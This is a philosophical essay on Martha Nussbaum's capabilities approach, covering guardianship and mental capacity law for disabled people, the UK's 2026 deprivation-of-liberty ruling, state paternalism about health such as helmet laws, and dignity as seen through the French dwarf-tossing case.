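If a guardian's vote is a poor way to express Sesha's equal standing, her standing may rest on something else. In *Love's Labor* (1999), her mother, Eva Kittay, bases equality on care. Everyone is some mother's child, alive only because somebody looked after them, and Kittay thinks this gives each person a claim on others that doesn't depend on what they can do. She also argues that society owes support to caregivers, because someone who spends her days meeting another person's needs can't easily meet her own.

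Nussbaum agrees about carers, and treats justice for carers as a separate problem from justice for the people they look after. The Kittays could share Sesha's care because university work is flexible and they could afford help. Most of that help came from women, and Eva Kittay notes with unease that such women earn little and get little respect.

Affection and companionship matter a great deal to Sesha, and nobody can offer them to her as options to take up later. The people around her have to be affectionate now, so their goal is a functioning rather than a capability. They can still follow her lead, because she shows delight in some things and not in others, and a good carer adjusts.

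In later work, Eva Kittay says that species membership matters because human beings share a form of life, including hopes, fears and ways of knowing the world. Wasserman and McMahan reply that if equal status requires taking part in this life, some human beings won't qualify, and if very little participation is enough, some pets will. Their reply is less of a problem for the argument in *Love's Labor*, since a person doesn't have to do anything to be someone's child.

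At the 2008 conference where Nussbaum presented her proposal, Bérubé gave McMahan a more practical argument. He said that every attempt to exclude some human beings from having rights has ended in catastrophe, so it is wiser to grant rights to everyone who is born. McMahan replied that he was still asking what makes killing a person worse than killing a squirrel. Bérubé's argument doesn't answer that question, but a legislature can still use it to decide whom to protect.

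Bérubé does not object to surrogate voting. He asked Nussbaum what guardians should do about unwise choices, citing an article on the right of people with developmental disabilities to eat too many doughnuts and take a nap. In his published response, *Equality, freedom, and/or justice for all* (2009), he adds that her reliance on surrogates is a challenge for disability studies, which emphasises disabled people representing themselves.

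### Capacity one decision at a time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that every adult can make her own decisions unless someone proves otherwise, and it requires others to take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as finding a setting where she is comfortable. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision.

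The test applies to one decision at one time, which is why lawyers call capacity decision-specific. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide a complex financial question but can decide what to buy at the local shop. Under the Act, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity, so Jamie may eat too many doughnuts if he understands what they will do to him.

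A man who can't understand this gets less freedom, because other people then decide in his best interests. Under the Act, those interests cover more than his health. Whoever decides must consider his wishes, feelings and values, and whether another option would restrict him less. If doughnuts are among his few pleasures, his carers have a good reason to buy him some. The Act applies to one decision at a time, so a man may be unable to decide about an operation and still be able to decide about lunch. Nussbaum's distinction is broader, since she speaks of whole areas of life in which the functioning may be the goal.

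A court can appoint a deputy to make decisions for someone who lacks capacity. According to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person who lacks capacity and has no family or friends must have an independent advocate for decisions about serious medical treatment or a long stay in hospital or a care home.

Voting is different because section 29 of the Act, which the law firm Wrigleys quotes, forbids anyone to make a voting decision on another person's behalf. Parliament abolished the old common-law bar on voting by reason of a person's mental state in 2006, and Alzheimer's Society's *Can people with dementia vote?* says people don't need mental capacity to vote. The legal publication Local Government Lawyer adds that neither a care home nor a deputy may stop someone from voting because they lack capacity.

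English law would therefore give Sesha a vote and forbid anyone to use it for her. Nussbaum could fairly object that Sesha's interests still go uncounted. But no official has to decide who is competent to vote, which protects people like Jamie from the low expectations that worried Nussbaum. Sesha also has the same legal standing as everyone else, without anyone having to pretend that she made a choice.

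### Will and preferences

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than English law in limiting what others may decide for disabled people. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets this strictly. It separates legal capacity, the power to hold rights and act on them, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. It holds that everyone has legal capacity and that poor decision-making skills are no reason to take it away.

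The Committee therefore rejects tests like the one in the English Act. It objects that people apply them in a discriminatory way to those with disabilities, and that they assume the inner workings of a mind can be accurately assessed. It says governments should replace guardianship and other forms of substitute decision-making with support, such as plain-language information or a trusted person who helps with communication, and that keeping guardianship alongside support isn't enough. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her "will and preferences", not on her best interests. The Committee still takes this position. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes its advice to North Korea to abolish guardianship and all substituted decision-making.

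The Committee is stricter about choice than Nussbaum, who allows a functioning to be the goal for an adult who can't choose. The Committee wants everyone to follow the adult's will as far as they can make it out. It also insists that people with disabilities have a right to take risks and make mistakes, the right Bérubé was asking about. This is a good correction for someone like Jamie, because a guardian with general powers could easily take over decisions that he could make with help.

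What Sesha would want is harder to judge. Suppose she has an infected tooth and pushes the dentist away. She clearly dislikes the dentist, but she may not connect the treatment with the pain stopping, so it would be odd to conclude that she prefers toothache. Someone with dementia may have left instructions or expressed opinions about treatment, but Sesha never could. Her parents would have to judge from what comforts and distresses her, and from the fact that almost everyone wants pain to end. A careful judgment of her best interests would use the same evidence. The two standards may differ in what they ask carers to look at first, but here both would probably lead to treatment with as little distress as possible.

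### Contented residents and the 2026 ruling

On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed how the law treats the feelings of people who lack capacity. The case was about deprivation of liberty, which entitles a person to safeguards, including court review, under the European Convention on Human Rights. Since its *Cheshire West* decision in 2014, the Court had treated people who lacked capacity as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and weren't free to leave, even if they seemed happy. Souresh and Cairns (2026), in *A new era for detention in care*, quote Lady Hale's explanation that "a gilded cage is still a cage". She also held that deprivation of liberty must mean the same for everyone, disabled or not.

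That is close to Nussbaum's argument for a single list. The 2014 test also concerned capability, since a resident whom staff would stop at the door has no opportunity to leave, even if she is content to stay. The test covered many people. Authorities received 13,700 requests to authorise such arrangements in the year before the decision and 332,455 in 2023/24.

In 2026 the Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. Judges and care staff now have to consider many factors, including the type and duration of the restrictions, their effects and whether the person objects. According to the government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), someone who lacks legal capacity can still give valid consent, provided she is conscious of her environment, has a basic understanding of it and can express that she accepts it. A passage of the judgment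 quoted in Clyde & Co's *Cheshire West no more* states that people too profoundly disabled to conceptualise leaving are not deprived of their liberty.

The ruling gives legal effect to what people with impairments feel about where they live, which is part of what the UN Committee wants. But a resident who consents also loses the safeguards. Sen's warning about relying on satisfaction applies especially to someone who has spent years in one institution and grown used to it. Oliver Lewis, the barrister for three charities in the case, fears that staff will misread people who don't use speech, and that residents who depend on their carers will be afraid to say what they want (International Bar Association, *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*, 2026). The government's guidance says that compliance isn't necessarily consent, and that nobody may conclude a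 person has consented where there is serious doubt.

The part of the ruling about profoundly disabled people is more defensible in theory than in practice. Being free to leave is worth little to someone who can't form the wish to leave. But the safeguards also provided independent assessors and a representative, and such a person especially needs outsiders to check on her care because she can't complain about it. She still has other protections, including the rule that carers must act in her best interests, and judges have begun to work out what her right to private life requires.

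The lower courts are applying the ruling case by case. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports that in October Judge Hilder found a woman known as BW to be a clear example of someone the state must protect, because she was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". A resident who has given up objecting, or never could object, depends on someone else to notice that something is wrong.

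## Bodily health and safety rules

Nussbaum has at times let government aim at bodily health itself for competent adults, and not only for people whose parents or guardians decide for them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she allowed government to promote people's health, within limits, as well as their opportunity to be healthy. By *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she opposed policies that make adults live healthily.

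### Nussbaum's four reasons

In her 2000 book, Nussbaum argues that some capabilities matter so much that government is "sometimes justified in promoting functioning rather than simply capability", even for adults. Health is the main example. Modern states regulate food, medicines and buildings, and she gives four reasons why they may do so.

One reason is that people find it hard to make informed choices about such things, and another is that learning enough to choose would be a burden even for those who could manage it. She also thinks health is too basic for government to leave entirely to choice. Finally, she suggests that health has value in itself, "independent of choice", so government may take a stand on its importance that to some extent bypasses what people choose.

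A government that justifies health and safety rules by the difficulty or burden of choosing well can claim to be helping people get what they already want. It can't claim this when it argues that health is basic and valuable, an argument that would apply even if choosing well were easy. That argument could justify much more interference, and it gives a person who ranks her health below other things more reason to complain.

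### Milk, seat belts and vegetables

A government that cared only about capabilities would have good reason to forbid dairies to sell milk contaminated with listeria. Shoppers can't see or taste the bacteria, and hardly anyone wants to read a laboratory report for every item in the basket each week. Hardly anyone wants listeria either, so the law gives shoppers what they would choose anyway. It also restricts dairies rather than shoppers, who can now pick up any carton and be nourished by it.

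A customer who wants raw milk is a harder case. He likes the taste, has read about the risk and accepts it. The difficulty and burden of inquiry don't justify stopping him, because he has already done the inquiry, and a warning label would help everyone else. A government that banned raw milk for his sake would have to rely on how basic or valuable health is. (It might also ban it for other people's sake, if he gives the milk to his children.)

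Nearly every driver already knows that seat belts save lives. Drivers go wrong by thinking one trip at a time. The danger on any one trip is tiny, so buckling up may never seem worth the trouble, even though the danger adds up over fifty years of driving. This failure of attention justifies a warning chime at least as well as a fine. The better argument for a seat belt law is that health is too basic to leave entirely to choice. Someone can lose nearly everything in a crash, buckling up takes two seconds, and the driver still decides where to go, how often and in which car.

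Suppose a government fined adults who ate fewer than five portions of vegetables a day. Nussbaum's first two reasons apply, since nutrition is a much more difficult subject than seat belts. They support clear labels, free advice and perhaps limits on the salt in bread, but they don't justify fining a dietitian who knowingly eats badly. The argument that health is basic is also weak here, since one poor dinner does little harm and meals are tied to family, religion, money and pleasure.

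The claim that health has value independent of choice is the only reason to fine the dietitian, and it is equally a reason for compulsory jogging and a national bedtime. Nussbaum says that government may bypass choice only "to some extent", but she doesn't say how far, and the claim about value doesn't help settle the limit.

### The change by 2011

Begon's *Capabilities for All?* (2017) counts four functionings that Nussbaum had earlier thought important enough to promote directly: health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason. By 2011 she had dropped all but dignity, the "one exception" she allows for adults, and she rejected Richard Arneson's view that government should make people live healthily.

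Begon describes two objections to Nussbaum's early work, which drew on Aristotle and defended an account of human flourishing. Some critics said she was imposing her own idea of a good life. Others, including Arneson, said that anyone with such an account ought to care whether people actually flourish, not just whether they could. Nussbaum moved away from both the account and Arneson's conclusion, towards political liberalism, the view associated with Rawls that government shouldn't base its policies on any one comprehensive account of the good life.

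Nussbaum's 2000 position was in tension with her other views from the start, though. In a reply to Arneson and others, also published in 2000, she already held that politics shouldn't endorse a comprehensive view of value. People of nearly every religion and philosophy value health, so she could have said that valuing it isn't a comprehensive view. But they don't all rank it equally high, and an ascetic who fasts until he is weak has a complaint when the state bypasses his choice because health is valuable regardless.

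Nussbaum's two books are still largely compatible. In 2011 she still finds reasonable safety regulation plausible, such as a ban on boxing without gloves. She would object only if losing the option left people unable to live with dignity, which she thinks is rare. Otherwise the capability approach "has little to say" and the matter is left to ordinary politics. Her 2011 position therefore still allows rules about milk and building materials, and the arguments from difficulty and burden still hold. But the argument that health is valuable independent of choice no longer justifies overriding adults. Voters may adopt safety rules, but health is no longer the goal that justice requires, so a country without a rule about boxing gloves isn't unjust for that reason.

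The two books fit together best if the test is how much an option matters to the way people live. The milk law and the rules on boxing gloves and seat belts all take away very little. Nussbaum treats the freedom to ride without a helmet as trivial, and it would be hard to say the same about what people eat. A distinction between rules about products, which Nussbaum would accept, and rules about lifestyle, which she would reject, fits milk and vegetables. It does not fully explain the remaining difference, because the rules on boxing gloves and seat belts are about what people do.

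Applying that test takes judgment, because the same option can matter more to one person than to another. Britain has exempted turban-wearing Sikhs from its motorcycle helmet law since 1976. Before then, they had to choose between riding and a religious duty, a much greater loss than the pleasure of riding bareheaded.

### Arneson's case for healthy lives

Arneson once thought that justice was about opportunities, so that a person who wastes a fair chance has no claim to another. In *Description of Research*, he recounts that a case the economist Marc Fleurbaey put to him in 1996 changed his mind. Bert, a young man, rides his motorcycle recklessly in a deserted place where he endangers only himself. He could have bought accident insurance but didn't. He crashes, and he will spend his life in a vegetative state unless surgeons perform a cheap operation that would restore him completely. If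 justice required only fair opportunities, society would owe Bert nothing, since he had them. Arneson thought it obvious that society should pay for the operation.

He now believes that justice requires bringing about good lives, fairly distributed. A gain counts for more the worse the person's life would otherwise be, and the more deserving she is. Opportunities matter only for their results. If we knew that an opportunity would never do anyone any good, he argues, we would have no duty to provide it.

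Bert's case is a weak objection to Nussbaum, because her threshold applies throughout a person's life. Without the operation Bert will have none of the ten capabilities, and Nussbaum can say that society owes them to him however he lost them. She excludes people in a permanent vegetative condition from equal entitlements, but Bert's condition is curable. The rest of Arneson's argument is a stronger objection.

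Arneson thinks that people can be wrong about what is good for them. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) describes his example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it is worthless because she has picked up a silly theory of art. Arneson says that the poem makes her life better anyway, though she would gain even more if she could appreciate it. A man who insists that being fit does nothing for him could be mistaken in the same way. He may still have every right to run his own life, whether or not he runs it well.

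Arneson also argues that a strict rule against paternalism is unfair to people who choose badly, because leaving everyone with the results of their own choices favors people who are patient and well informed. A cigarette ban, for example, would deprive a disciplined occasional smoker of a small pleasure but might give a heavy smoker another fifteen years of life. If the heavy smoker would otherwise have the worse life, his gain counts for more on Arneson's principle, and refusing the ban out of respect for choice would put the luckier smoker's interests ahead of his.

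Many people would object that such a ban insults smokers. Arneson denies that it is disrespectful in itself to act on a justified belief that someone is incompetent in some respect. That is convincing when a man takes the car keys from a friend who drives badly at night. But a government acts on a belief about millions of people, some of whom are competent, and the belief isn't justified about them. An argument from fairness would still support the ban, as long as the competent smokers lose less than the others gain.

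Arneson accepts hard paternalism in principle but would limit it in practice. He thinks that autonomy is itself one of the goods in a life, that states are often clumsy, and that interference can stigmatise the people it singles out.

### Nussbaum's answer

Nussbaum's explicit answer to Arneson in 2011 is only that she and Sen value choice highly. Arneson could accept that, add choice to his list of goods and weigh it against health. Nussbaum has a better answer elsewhere in the same chapter, where she gives practical reason a special place among the ten capabilities because it should run through all the others. If people are well nourished but have no say in planning their own health and nutrition, others are looking after them "the way we take care of infants", and their situation falls short of human dignity. On this view the state can't simply trade a little choice for more health, because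 health that someone else has organised is worth less to the person who has it.

This is a good objection to a compulsory diet but a much weaker one to a limit on the salt in bread, because shoppers can plan their meals as before.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* raises a related objection to Arneson. If autonomy is just one good among many, a big enough gain in health should outweigh it, and his reasons for restraint look too weak to set a limit in principle. The paper proposes that a good should count towards a person's well-being only if she wouldn't rationally reject it after reflection. That seems right about some goods, but it would protect few people from health laws. Smokers, for example, rarely reject health. They think both health and smoking are good, and they won't give up smoking to be healthier.

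This also complicates Nussbaum's talk of choice. Hardly anyone wants to be ill for its own sake, so nobody needs the option of bad health. People want things that happen to damage their health, and it matters whether the damage can be removed without removing the thing. Manufacturers can take lead out of paint without changing its colour. But climbing in the Himalayas is always risky, so a government could only keep climbers safe by stopping them from climbing. Respect for choice is therefore a much stronger objection to banning Himalayan climbing than to banning lead paint.

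### What other capabilities need from health

Claassen uses the term "capability support" for promoting one functioning because other capabilities depend on it. A man with untreated diabetes may lose his sight, and with it his driving licence, his job and his football. A government that gets him to take his medicine protects his ability to pursue whatever he cares about, so it needn't claim to know better than he does what a good life is. Capability support may be the most attractive way to read Nussbaum's remark that health is too basic to leave entirely to choice.

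The argument requires that being healthy, and not just being *able* to be healthy, supports other capabilities. Nussbaum couldn't tell whether Wolff and de-Shalit, in discussing fertile functionings, meant that affiliation promotes other capabilities or that the ability to form affiliations does, and she feared that "alliteration has superseded theoretical clarity". With health, the support fairly clearly comes from being healthy. A diabetic with a free clinic round the corner has the capability to be healthy, but if he never goes, he will still lose his sight.

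The argument is also stronger for health than for skills. An adult who has forgotten how to read can relearn in evening classes, but no clinic can restore a retina that diabetes has destroyed. If a government waits for people to change their minds, the damage will sometimes already be permanent.

Wolff and de-Shalit also thought that people need to be able to count on what they have. Nussbaum adopted the idea in 2011 as "capability security", but *On Fertile Functionings* (de-Shalit and Wolff 2013) notes that their own name for it was "secure functionings". To secure the diabetic's capability, a government has to make sure that his insurance doesn't lapse and the clinic doesn't close, but to secure the functioning, his health, it may also have to protect him from his own neglect.

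Even so, capability support justifies less than it first appears to. Many people with chronic illnesses work, vote, raise children and enjoy themselves, so the argument applies much better to going blind than to being unfit. The capabilities at stake also belong to the man who is neglecting himself. If he understands that he may go blind and refuses to take his medicine, he is giving up his future options as well as his health, so the objection from respect still applies. Education and friendship also support other capabilities, so the argument may extend beyond health.

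### Whether health is a capability at all

Tengland (2019), in *Health and capabilities*, thinks health doesn't belong on Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Her entry, "being able to have good health", could mean that people are able to become healthy. But that standard would be too low, since a country where everyone was ill and could recover if they chose to wouldn't be a decent one. The entry could also mean that people are able to exercise the health they already have, as someone who has learned to read is able to pick up a book. But people can't choose when to exercise their health in that way, because they can't leave their balance or their ability to think switched off until they want to use it.

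Tengland concludes that health is a functioning and that every capability includes some health. Play, for example, requires movement and imagination, and affiliation requires the ability to feel emotions. He points out that Nussbaum uses health in two ways, as an item on her list and as part of the internal capabilities that people bring to everything else, and that she doesn't explain how the two are related.

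In Tengland's view, a society has failed if people born with the potential for health reach adulthood without a decent degree of it. Adults should then have a real opportunity to stay healthy, which they may decide not to take. In practice this is close to Nussbaum's position, since she already wants children to be healthy, not just able to be healthy. Tengland argues that health is necessary, but he doesn't infer that a government may force it on an adult.

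He concludes that no liberal government can guarantee everyone a minimum for life, because some adults who are free to ruin their health will do so and lose other capabilities as a result. This is uncomfortable for any theory with a threshold. Nussbaum says that a just society must secure the threshold for every citizen. She could mean that it must bring people up to the threshold and keep the means of staying there within reach. That is a reasonable demand, but it would still leave some people below the threshold, which would not be an injustice.

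The philosopher Sridhar Venkatapuram instead broadens health into a "meta-capability", the overall ability to achieve a cluster of basic capabilities and functionings much like those on Nussbaum's list, and argues that human dignity entitles everyone to enough of it. On this definition, a woman with no disease is less healthy if she can't safely leave her house. Tengland objects that definitions of this kind put the environment inside health, so that clean drinking water becomes both a cause of health and a part of it. They also make it harder to describe the problem of the diabetic who is going blind because he won't take his medicine, since health and choice rarely conflict if promoting health just means promoting capabilities.

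Jennifer Prah Ruger, who writes on health and justice, divides health capability into health functioning and health agency, which is a person's ability to pursue health goals and manage her own care. Two women might have the same blood pressure, one because she understands her condition and the other because her husband counts out her pills. The second would have trouble managing her condition if he died. Even a government that cares mainly about health therefore has a reason to be wary of taking over people's care, since doing so may improve their health now but leave them less able to look after it later.

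### Michigan's helmet law

Until 2012 Michigan required all motorcyclists to wear helmets. That April it began letting riders aged 21 or over go without if they had at least $20,000 of medical cover and had either passed a safety course or held a motorcycle licence endorsement for two years. *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law on Helmet Use, Fatalities, and Head Injuries* (Carter et al., 2017) compares the twelve months before the change with the twelve months after, using police crash reports from across the state linked to a registry of patients in trauma hospitals.

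| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Riders in crashes who wore a helmet | 93.2% | 70.8% |
| Riders in crashes who died | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Trauma patients with a head injury | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| Trauma patients who needed neurosurgery | 3.7% | 6.5% |

The fall in helmet use is the clearest result. More than a fifth of the riders who crashed had apparently been wearing helmets only because the law required it.

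The death rate hardly changed, and opponents of helmet laws could fairly point to that. But the same study found that riders without helmets had about 1.8 times the odds of dying, after adjusting for factors such as alcohol and speed limits. If that is right, the fall in helmet use should have raised the death rate from 3.3% to only about 3.9%, a rise that one year of crashes in one state could easily fail to show. Head injuries are more common, so changes in their rate are easier to detect. A similar calculation from the study's odds for head injury predicts a rise to about 48.5%, close to the observed 49.6%.

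The study had no comparison state, so something else that changed in 2012 could have contributed to the increase in head injuries. It also looked only at riders who had crashed, so its percentages wouldn't reveal a rise in total crashes and injuries if the repeal persuaded more people to ride. Still, the repeal very probably caused more head injuries, and the size of the increase fits what helmets are known to do.

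A brain injury can take away memory, speech, self-control and the ability to plan, so it damages a person's capabilities about as badly as any injury can. Nussbaum also thinks the freedom at stake is trivial. If health ever justifies a rule for competent adults, it should here, and her 2011 position allows voters to adopt one.

The figures can't show whether the riders chose freely. A soft paternalist would want to know whether they understood the risk, and nobody asked them. Michigan's conditions are a rough substitute, since a rider over 21 with training or experience probably knows what he is doing, and the insurance answers part of the complaint that other people will pay for his care. ($20,000 wouldn't go far after brain surgery.)

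The results matter directly to Arneson, because he judges a policy by how people's lives go. He would also need to know how much riders enjoyed going without a helmet, which a trauma registry doesn't record. Someone who thinks competent adults may take serious risks with their own bodies would find another hundred head injuries very sad but would still not think they justified the helmet law. Better data could persuade that person to support safety courses and cheaper helmets, but not to require a trained, insured forty-year-old to wear one.

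## Dignity and the option to be humiliated

Nussbaum gave up the exception for adults' health but kept the one for dignity, which she defends with an imaginary scheme in which the US government gives every citizen a penny. The government treats citizens who hand the penny back with respect and humiliates those who keep it. Nussbaum thinks that no government may do this, because it owes everyone respect and should not make that respect optional.

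The scheme is awkward for anyone who cares only about capabilities, because every citizen has the capability to be treated with respect. The government supplies the money, so nobody is too poor to buy it. The scheme even fits the wording of Nussbaum's list, which includes "being able to be treated as a dignified being".

### What is wrong with the penny

The price is part of the problem, since charging for respect implies that people had no claim to it. But the scheme would still be wrong without a price. Suppose the government treats everyone respectfully unless they tick a box on a form. One man ticks it, out of bravado or self-loathing, and from then on the clerks at the tax office have to sneer at him. He chose this and could have avoided it for free, but the clerks are still wrong to sneer at him, and the government is wrong to instruct them to.

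Nussbaum usually argues that a government should aim at capabilities rather than functionings because it should respect people's choices. That reason can't support an option to be humiliated, because the government would be appealing to respect for a citizen to justify treating him with contempt.

Dignity is half of one entry on the list, affiliation, but it is also the reason for all the others. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum holds that the basic entitlements are implicit in the idea of human dignity and of a life worthy of it. Someone who turns down a medical check-up gives up one thing his dignity entitles him to, but a government that may humiliate him has stopped recognising the standing that entitles him to any of them. Nussbaum makes the exception because of the part dignity plays in "generating the entire capabilities list", and she compares the exception to the ban on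 slavery, which holds even against a voluntary contract.

One objection is that people often waive their claim to respect. A comedian may invite his friends to insult him on stage, and they don't wrong him by doing it. It isn't clear why he couldn't also waive his claim to respect from the government. The best answer is probably that a government acts in everyone's name. When its clerks sneer at a citizen, they do it on behalf of people who never agreed to have him treated as an inferior, and they lower his public standing in a way that his friends can't.

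### A duty on the state and a duty on the citizen

The penny example imposes a duty only on the government. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, observe that the functioning it requires is "by the state, not by citizens". Unlike compulsory schooling, which makes children do something, it doesn't require citizens to do or feel anything, and they remain free to despise themselves.

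In one sense, Nussbaum has made an exception. Being treated respectfully is something a person *is*, so it counts as a functioning, and the citizen can't decline it. But when she says that government "should refuse to humiliate" people, she is giving it a rule of conduct rather than a goal. Suppose an official could frighten five landlords out of humiliating their tenants by publicly humiliating a sixth. He would have a reason to do it if his goal were that as few people as possible suffer humiliation, but Nussbaum's rule forbids it.

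So the penny example is better read as a rule about how the government must act while it pursues capabilities. Similar rules, such as the rule that police may not torture suspects, don't look like exceptions to the capability goal either. The rule against humiliation could equally bind a hospital, or a company that runs a chatbot. The usual objections to requiring functionings also don't apply to it. A government that declines to humiliate a man isn't interfering with his liberty, because he can look for someone else to do it. A believer who seeks humiliation as a spiritual discipline can join a strict monastery instead.

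A duty on citizens not to abase themselves would be very different, and some of Nussbaum's earlier language comes close to implying one. In 2000 she thought government might directly promote dignity, among other functionings, in adults, and in 2006 she still made functioning the goal in the whole "area of self-respect and dignity". Self-respect depends partly on how people think and behave, so a government that took this goal literally would have to concern itself with how citizens treat themselves.

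Nussbaum doesn't go that far when discussing cases. According to Formosa and Mackenzie, in her 2000 book she leaves citizens free to enter private relationships that involve humiliation or domination, and objects only when the state itself offers humiliation as an option. They infer that the state should protect this freedom without encouraging anyone to use it.

### Manuel Wackenheim's job

A French case tested the wider duty. In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began to earn a living by letting customers in discotheques throw him short distances onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. Patrick Frydman's *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995) traces these "dwarf tossing" shows to English-speaking countries, particularly Australia. On 25 October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show planned for that day, and Wackenheim went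 to court.

He won at first in the administrative court in Versailles, which found no evidence that the show would disturb public order. The court added that even if the show was degrading, the mayor couldn't ban it without a particular local reason. In a parallel case from Aix-en-Provence, a court in Marseille held that the activity didn't affront human dignity.

In October 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed both decisions. French mayors may act in advance to prevent breaches of public order (Stirn, 2024), which had traditionally meant tranquillity, safety and health. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the court added respect for human dignity and upheld the ban, although Wackenheim took part freely, for pay and with safety precautions. Morsang-sur-Orge (2025), in the programme for a conference on the ruling's thirtieth anniversary, called it the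 first ruling to make dignity part of public order.

Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) sets out both sides' arguments. Wackenheim argued that dignity consists in having a job, that France had no work for dwarfs, and that the ban was therefore the real affront to his dignity. His lawyer asked whether mayors were becoming censors of public morality, and thought it strange to single out a marginal, inoffensive act when French society tolerated so much real violence.

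France replied that the ban protected Wackenheim's own right to respect as a human being. It argued that the indignity came specifically from his physical characteristics, and that a debate about throwing people of ordinary size would be very different. It also said it would be shocking to give up a basic principle for one man's material interests, at the expense of the community he belonged to.

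The Committee found no violation, but it ruled only on his discrimination claim. It refused to consider his privacy complaint because he hadn't raised it in the French courts, and it dismissed several others as inadmissible. On discrimination, the Committee held that the ban covered only dwarfs for an objective reason, since only they could be thrown, and that France had shown it was necessary for public order, including considerations of dignity. It accepted that other activities might deserve a ban on similar grounds but didn't think this made the ban discriminatory.

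The claim that only dwarfs can be thrown is weak, because a strong customer could also throw a small adult without dwarfism. France explained more honestly that the spectacle depended on Wackenheim being a dwarf. The Committee didn't directly decide whether protecting a man's dignity can justify overriding his own choice about it.

### Whose dignity the ban protected

The penny example doesn't support the ban. No official threw Wackenheim or ordered anyone to throw him, and a government doesn't insult someone by permitting others to do so. France needed a reason that applied to a private agreement between him and the discotheque.

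France called dignity Wackenheim's right. But people can usually waive their rights, and a right that the authorities enforce over its holder's protests works much more like a duty. The mayor's order formally applied to the show and not to the performer, much as a milk law applies to dairies and not to shoppers. That distinction matters less here than it does with milk, because Wackenheim was losing his living.

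By the ordinary standards of the capability approach, the ban left him worse off. The company stopped putting on the shows after the 1995 ruling, and he told the Committee he had been out of work since. Unifrance's synopsis of *The Scandalous Adventures of the Flying Dwarf*, a documentary about him, describes a former star, "Mister Skyman", who now lives on welfare in what he calls a "mouse hole", and dates his decline from the ban. The synopsis can't establish that the act would have lasted, since audiences may soon have tired of it. But he clearly lost work he valued, and neither side mentioned France offering him other work.

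A defender of the ban could answer that Wackenheim's own complaint undermines his consent. If France really had no other work for dwarfs, perhaps he agreed to be thrown only because he had to. That may be partly true, though he says he enjoyed the fame. Even so, taking away the best of a few bad options doesn't make someone's choice freer. A government worried about his options should have helped him find other work before it closed the show.

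The better argument for the ban is that it protects other people with dwarfism. A crowd that gets used to treating a man as a projectile because of his body may mistreat others with similar bodies. In the United States, two members of Little People of America, an association of people with dwarfism, persuaded Florida to outlaw the practice in 1989. This argument would explain why Wackenheim's physical characteristics mattered so much to France, and what France meant by the community he belonged to. It also requires no duty to respect oneself, because the ban would protect other people's capability to live without humiliation. The Committee's account of the case contains no evidence about whether the shows harmed other people with dwarfism.

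His lawyer's warning about censorship has some support. According to the French textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* (Les Carrés Rouge), the Conseil d'État stopped a show by the comedian Dieudonné in 2014, citing a serious risk to values that included human dignity. The textbook calls that order controversial. The concern was what he might say about other people, not that he would degrade himself, so the case doesn't show that the 1995 ruling was wrong, but it does show that a power to protect dignity can be used well beyond discotheques.

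The textbook also quotes the reason for not requiring local circumstances, which is that dignity can't mean different things in different towns. That is right about people's equal standing but much less convincing about which activities are degrading, since the judges in Marseille and Paris had looked at the same act and disagreed. Nussbaum's argument from pluralism applies to such disagreements and counts against enforcing either answer for the performer's own sake.

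### Aristotle, Kant and two kinds of dignity

Formosa and Mackenzie think that Nussbaum's account conflates two kinds of dignity. The first, which they call status dignity, is the standing that makes a person worthy of respect. People either have it or don't, and they don't lose it by behaving badly. The second, achievement dignity, is a quality of a person's conduct or condition, and it comes in degrees. A man who loses his temper and abuses someone in public has less achievement dignity for a while but the same status dignity as before.

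Nussbaum takes from Kant the idea that each person is an end, and from Aristotle the idea that human beings are needy, sociable animals whose dignity includes their bodily needs. She uses Aristotle's idea to correct Kant, who in her view sets reason apart from the rest of human nature. Formosa and Mackenzie reply that Kant also thought moral capacities develop slowly and through contact with other people. On their reading, he would give status dignity to almost everyone Nussbaum does, including young children and nearly all people with cognitive disabilities.

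Kant thought that people have duties to themselves, including a duty never to treat themselves merely as a means, whereas Nussbaum derives no such duties from dignity. A Kantian could therefore say that Wackenheim wronged himself by serving as a projectile, but would need a further argument to show that a mayor may enforce the duty.

Formosa and Mackenzie see a deeper conflict between Nussbaum's Aristotelianism, which gives her reason to aim at functionings, and her political liberalism, which gives her reason to aim only at capabilities. In their reading, she follows Aristotle on compulsory schooling, which she defends even where the Amish would never agree to it, but follows liberalism on whether people may choose humiliation in private life.

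Formosa and Mackenzie doubt that Nussbaum can keep the public and private spheres apart. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin argued that women who are dominated at home can't be equal citizens outside it, because the domination damages their self-respect. Nussbaum resists the conclusion that the state must secure equality at home, since some religious communities would reject it. Formosa and Mackenzie want her to accept a mildly perfectionist liberalism that insists on adequate self-respect in private as well as public life. But a government can act on Okin's point without compulsion, by giving a wife property rights, a refuge and a decent chance of a job. All of these enlarge her capabilities and leave her free to stay.

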